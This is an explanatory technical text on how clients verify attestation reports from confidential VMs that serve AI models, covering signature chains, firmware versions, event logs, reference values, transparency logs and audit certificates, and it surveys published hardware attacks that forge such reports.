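Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks on an attestation report: the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement matches a trusted reference value, and the random number is fresh. These checks can identify the software a VM started with. If a program hashed the weights later, the verifier also has to check the event log, the program, and everything else the program recorded.

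The order of the checks matters because each one relies on the earlier ones. For example, the verifier can't trust a correct weight digest until it has checked the signature, because anyone could have written that digest.

### The signature and the patch level

On AMD machines, the processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip, and a chain of certificates links the key to AMD's root key. Meta builds the root key into its client software, so a server can't supply a false one.

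The verifier also needs a current revocation list, which names the certificates the manufacturer has withdrawn. In late 2025, researchers built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists so that the bot's reports would fail, and asked verifiers to fetch the version published after November 9. A verifier still using an older list would accept the fake reports.

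A genuine processor may be running firmware with known flaws, so the report includes version numbers for the processor's updatable software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD stops old firmware from claiming a newer version. Each chip contains a secret root seed. For each updatable component, the chip starts with a seed for version 255 and hashes it once for every version it steps down:

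seed(254) = H(seed(255)), seed(253) = H(seed(254)), and so on

Firmware at version 10 receives values derived from seed(10), which is 245 hashes from the start. It can keep hashing to get the seeds for versions 9 and 8, but to get seed(11) it would have to run the hash function backwards. The signing key depends on these seeds, so version 10 can't produce a signature that matches the certificate for version 11.

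The verifier then refuses any version below its minimum. In Meta's system, the orchestrator VM checks the language model's VM. Each phone sends its minimum versions with the request, and the orchestrator applies the phone's minimum or its own, whichever is higher.

The verifier must also reject a VM with debugging turned on, because the host can read that VM's memory through the processor's debug commands.

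If these checks pass and nobody has stolen the key, the verifier knows that a genuine processor with acceptable firmware signed the report. It doesn't yet know when the processor signed it or what the VM was running.

### Freshness and the connection

The verifier next checks that the report contains the random number it sent and the public key used on its encrypted connection.

A match shows that the report is new and that the attested VM vouched for this key, but it doesn't guarantee that the client's data will go to that VM. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate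 server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

Attestation identifies software but not the particular machine running it, so an attacker could present a weight digest that matches the legitimate VM while the replies come from somewhere else.

### The measurements, from launch to the closing entry

The remaining five checks concern the measurements themselves:

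| Check | What the verifier knows if it passes | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The launch measurement matches its reference value | Which software the VM started with | What loaded afterwards, unless the starting software enforces it |
| Replaying the event log gives the register's value | The log contains every digest that programs submitted to the register, in order | Whether the digests are true |
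| The entries for each boot stage match, up to the agent or the image that contains it | Which program was supposed to measure the artifacts | Whether that program works correctly, or whether something altered it as it ran |
| The artifact entries match, and each appears exactly once | Which weights, templates and settings the agent reported | Whether the loader used the same bytes |
| The closing entry is in its place | Where the loading phase ended | What has happened in the VM since |

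For AMD machines, *AMD SEV-SNP* lists an open-source tool, sev-snp-measure, that calculates the expected launch measurement.

To learn whether the loader used the bytes that the agent hashed, the verifier, or somebody it trusts, has to read the agent's code.

The verifier can accept more than one hash for an entry. Imamura describes policies that pair a file's path with a list of permitted hashes, such as those of every approved version of a library, and policies that reject versions with severe vulnerabilities. A list of forbidden hashes isn't enough to check the agent, because a previously unseen agent that reports false measurements won't be on it.

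Some systems need fewer comparisons. In Tinfoil's design, the launch measurement covers the boot software, the settings and the root hash of the weights, so the verifier can check all three with one comparison. Meta's client checks a signed bundle of proofs instead of replaying a log.

The client also depends on the software that performs these checks. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that verifiers have to parse data that an attacker may have written, often with large C and C++ libraries that have had serious flaws. A bug in the code for one type of processor can compromise the results for all of them. Their system runs each platform's checking code in a sandbox and puts that code's digest in the signed result, so a client can decide whether to trust the code. With hardware-accelerated cryptography, the system added less than 3 milliseconds to checking an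 AMD report.

### One report accepted and one refused

Suppose a client expects weights with digest 35 and an agent with digest 12, and receives reports from two machines. Registers again hold two-digit numbers, H is the remainder after division by 97, and 99 is the closing entry.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, patch level, freshness and launch measurement | Pass | Pass |
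| Log entries for the agent, the weights and the close | 12, 35, 99 | 58, 35, 99 |
| Register value in the report | 21 | 47 |
| Register value from replaying the log | 21 | 47 |
| Weight digest | 35, as expected | 35, as expected |
| Agent's digest | 12, as expected | 58, unknown |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

Client software that only searched the log for 35 would accept both machines.

Machine B may have the right weights despite the refusal. Program 58 may submit 35 as a constant without hashing anything, or it may be the honest agent with a bug fix released that morning. The report looks the same in both cases, so the client needs a trustworthy source to identify program 58 before it can accept machine B.

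### Where reference values come from

In an AI service, reference values often come from the provider, the party that the client is trying to check.

A program's digest identifies the program but doesn't guarantee how it will behave, a problem Imamura traces to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. Somebody therefore has to inspect the agent's code, and the client needs a reliable link between the inspected code and the digest in the report.

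A reproducible build supplies that link for public code. Anybody can compile the source and get the same bytes, and so the same digest. Tinfoil builds its VM image this way, from inputs with fixed versions. For each release, an automated job on GitHub calculates and signs the expected measurements, and the public log service Sigstore records them. The client's software compares these values with those in the attestation report before it sends any prompts. Most customers will never rebuild the image, but they benefit if somebody else does and publishes any mismatch.

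A published reference value may not guarantee that the model's weights stay the same. Tinfoil's clients connect to a router in its own confidential VM, and the router checks the VM that runs the model. The router's measured code ties each model name to one GitHub repository, so Tinfoil can't point the name at a different repository without changing the router's measurement. But the router accepts the repository's latest release, so Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights and the router's measurement wouldn't change. The release would be public, so a client that needs particular weights should compare the root hash in the release with one it has already checked.

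Some software doesn't compile to the same bytes each time, and some source code is secret. Hugenroth and colleagues proposed attestable builds for these cases in 2025, and Imamura adopts the method. A build program runs inside a confidential VM or similar hardware. It hashes the source code and the build settings, compiles the code, and measures the result. It then requests an attestation report and puts this value in the free field:

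H(digest of source, digest of settings, measurement of compiled program)

A verifier that trusts the build program can confirm that the compiled program came from source code with a given digest, without seeing the code. The build program must be open to inspection, because a malicious compiler inside it could add a backdoor and still get a valid certificate.

### Public logs of approved artifacts

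A dishonest provider could prepare a special image for one customer and send that customer a matching reference value. Transparency logs make this harder to hide. The provider enters the digest of every approved artifact in a public log, and clients refuse any artifact without proof of an entry. A logged artifact can still be unsafe, but its entry is evidence that others can find.

Meta, whose log Cloudflare keeps, divides its artifacts into two groups:

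- Binaries, revocation lists and the identities of authorized host machines are auditable, and Meta makes them available to eligible researchers.
- Models and system prompts are private. Their digests go into the log, but outsiders can't examine the files.

An outsider can find out that Meta has logged a new model, but not whether it is smaller than the old one or has been trained to behave differently. Meta's client can check that Meta has logged the model, which is a weaker check than comparing the model's digest with that of a known model.

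Meta notes that Cloudflare's third-party log is a simple one that is not based on a Merkle tree. In a Merkle-tree log, the operator publishes a root hash that covers every entry. Anyone who saved an earlier root can ask for proof that the current log still contains the earlier entries unchanged. Without such proofs, outsiders must trust Cloudflare not to remove entries or show different logs to different people.

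Entries for base images also expire after weeks, and entries for models expire after months. If Meta releases a bad artifact by accident, it can add the artifact to a revocation list. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, but each list's signature is valid for 24 hours, so a host that withheld newer lists from a VM could keep a revoked artifact in use for up to a day.

WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record the attestation evidence and Cloudflare's signatures for their requests. They can export these reports for an expert to examine later.

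### Certificates for code and weights that stay secret

A log of private models leaves the client with digests it can't interpret. Imamura's attestable audit attaches a test result to such a digest. An audit program runs in protected hardware, examines the secret artifact, and produces an attestation report that covers the artifact's digest, the test settings and the result. For secret source code, the verifier combines this certificate with one from an attestable build:

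1. The build certificate links the running program's measurement to a source digest.
2. The audit certificate links the same source digest to the test results.
3. The verifier confirms that both certificates also contain the same digest of the build settings.

If the digests agree, the verifier knows that the running program came from code that produced those results.

One of Imamura's examples is an open-source inference server with secret weights. It needs no build certificate because the audit program tests the weight file directly. The program might measure how well the model resists prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions in text the model reads. The client checks the server's code against public source, then checks that the audit certificate contains the weight digest the server reported. The client can then rely on the certificate for the model's score without access to its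 weights.

Imamura's prototype was much simpler. It ran in Intel SGX, which protects one program instead of a whole VM. It took a Python script, checked its syntax, scanned it with the security tool Bandit, and produced a signed report that tied the results to the script's digest. The prototype implemented only certificate production and didn't include an attestable build, test a model, or check a running service against a certificate.

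Schnabl and colleagues tested a model with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In their protocol, the serving software downloads the audit's attestation, hashes the model the provider loads, and aborts if the hash doesn't match the one in the attestation. The prototype ran on CPUs because AWS Nitro Enclaves lacked GPU support. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an unprotected GPU.

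A developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones, so Imamura recommends that clients specify in advance which tests they require. A certificate also depends on the hardware that produced it, so if the manufacturer revokes that machine's firmware version, somebody has to run the audit again on a patched machine.

### Withholding the decryption key

These checks protect only the clients that run them. The owner of secret weights can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a VM that passes attestation, so a VM with a wrong measurement is automatically denied the key.

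NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the model provider distributes encrypted weights and decides which measurements to approve. A separate key-release authority checks the VM's evidence and sends the decryption key if the evidence meets the policy. If a hostile host replaces the measuring agent, the measurement changes, the authority withholds the key, and the VM can't read the weights.

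This mainly protects the model owner, whose weights stay hidden from the people who run the machines. It also helps protect the user from a malicious host, since a tampered VM can't serve the real model. But NVIDIA says the design doesn't address a malicious VM image from the model provider, a compromised key-release administrator, or physical attacks.

Suppose an owner advertises Llama-3.1-405B but wants to serve the 70B version. Because the owner writes the release policy, the owner can approve a second image that loads the smaller model. The owner could also leave the smaller model unencrypted, so the VM needs no key. The authority would be following its policy correctly in either case.

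Users can protect their prompts the same way. Tinfoil's client software sends a prompt only after the VM has passed its checks, so a VM with an unknown measurement never receives the text. But a key or prompt can't be taken back once the VM has received it. If an attacker breaks into the VM after that, a later failed check won't protect the secret.

### When attackers can forge the report

A forged report signed with a stolen key can pass every check in the procedure. The forger prepares a log that matches the invented register values, and includes the client's random number and their own public key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

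Researchers published several ways to forge reports in 2025 and 2026:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Hardware whose reports the attacker can forge |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | A device on the memory bus | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A device on the memory bus and control of the operating system kernel | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 |
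| Root seed extraction (2026) | Control of the host and its firmware | AMD EPYC Milan |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access and control of the host | Intel TDX with DDR5 memory |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD Zen 5, and possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the same data encrypted with the same key always gives the same result. An attacker who watches the memory bus can therefore learn which encrypted values correspond to which data. The researchers told SecurityWeek that TEE.fail also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential VM.

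Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Because the signing key for every firmware version can be calculated from the seed, an attacker who has it can forge a report that appears to come from a fully patched chip. Raising the minimum accepted firmware version doesn't help the verifier, since the attacker can calculate the key for the new version too.

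The DDRop and Mior attacks need no stolen key because they falsify the launch measurement before genuine hardware signs it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device built from $159 of parts to drop chosen memory writes, which let them give a malicious TDX VM the launch measurement of a trusted one. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes a similar result on AMD hardware without tampering with the memory modules. A VM with a false launch measurement can extend its run-time registers with the expected digests, so its event log replays correctly.

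### How manufacturers and operators have responded

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel says its technology does not promise to prevent such physical attacks. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after learning which key was stolen. A thief could also take the key from a processor long before a data center buys that processor second-hand.

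AMD is fixing Mior. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that AMD had firmware dated August 12 and planned to give server makers a platform update in December. Verifiers will need to raise the minimum versions they accept once operators have installed the fix.

Operators can limit which machines a client will accept. Meta logs the identities of its authorized hosts, so a client that checks them can reject a report signed with a key stolen from somebody else's processor. This doesn't help if a Meta insider tampers with an authorized machine. To guard against that, Meta relies on physical security in its data centers and on a third-party relay that makes it hard to direct a specific user to a particular machine.

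*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence of where the VM runs by combining a TDX report with a signed statement from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. The verifier compares the measurements in both and checks that they came from the same machine, so a forger who has stolen an Intel key also needs the cloud company's TPM evidence. The researchers tested the system on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. They didn't build a version for AMD SEV-SNP, which lacks the run-time registers that the comparison uses.

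The method assumes that the cloud company certifies its TPMs honestly and keeps attackers away from its machines. This assumption is plausible if the company rents servers to an AI provider and would gain little from helping the provider cheat. If the AI provider owns the data center, it controls both the machines and the TPM certificates, so the additional evidence doesn't protect clients from the provider.
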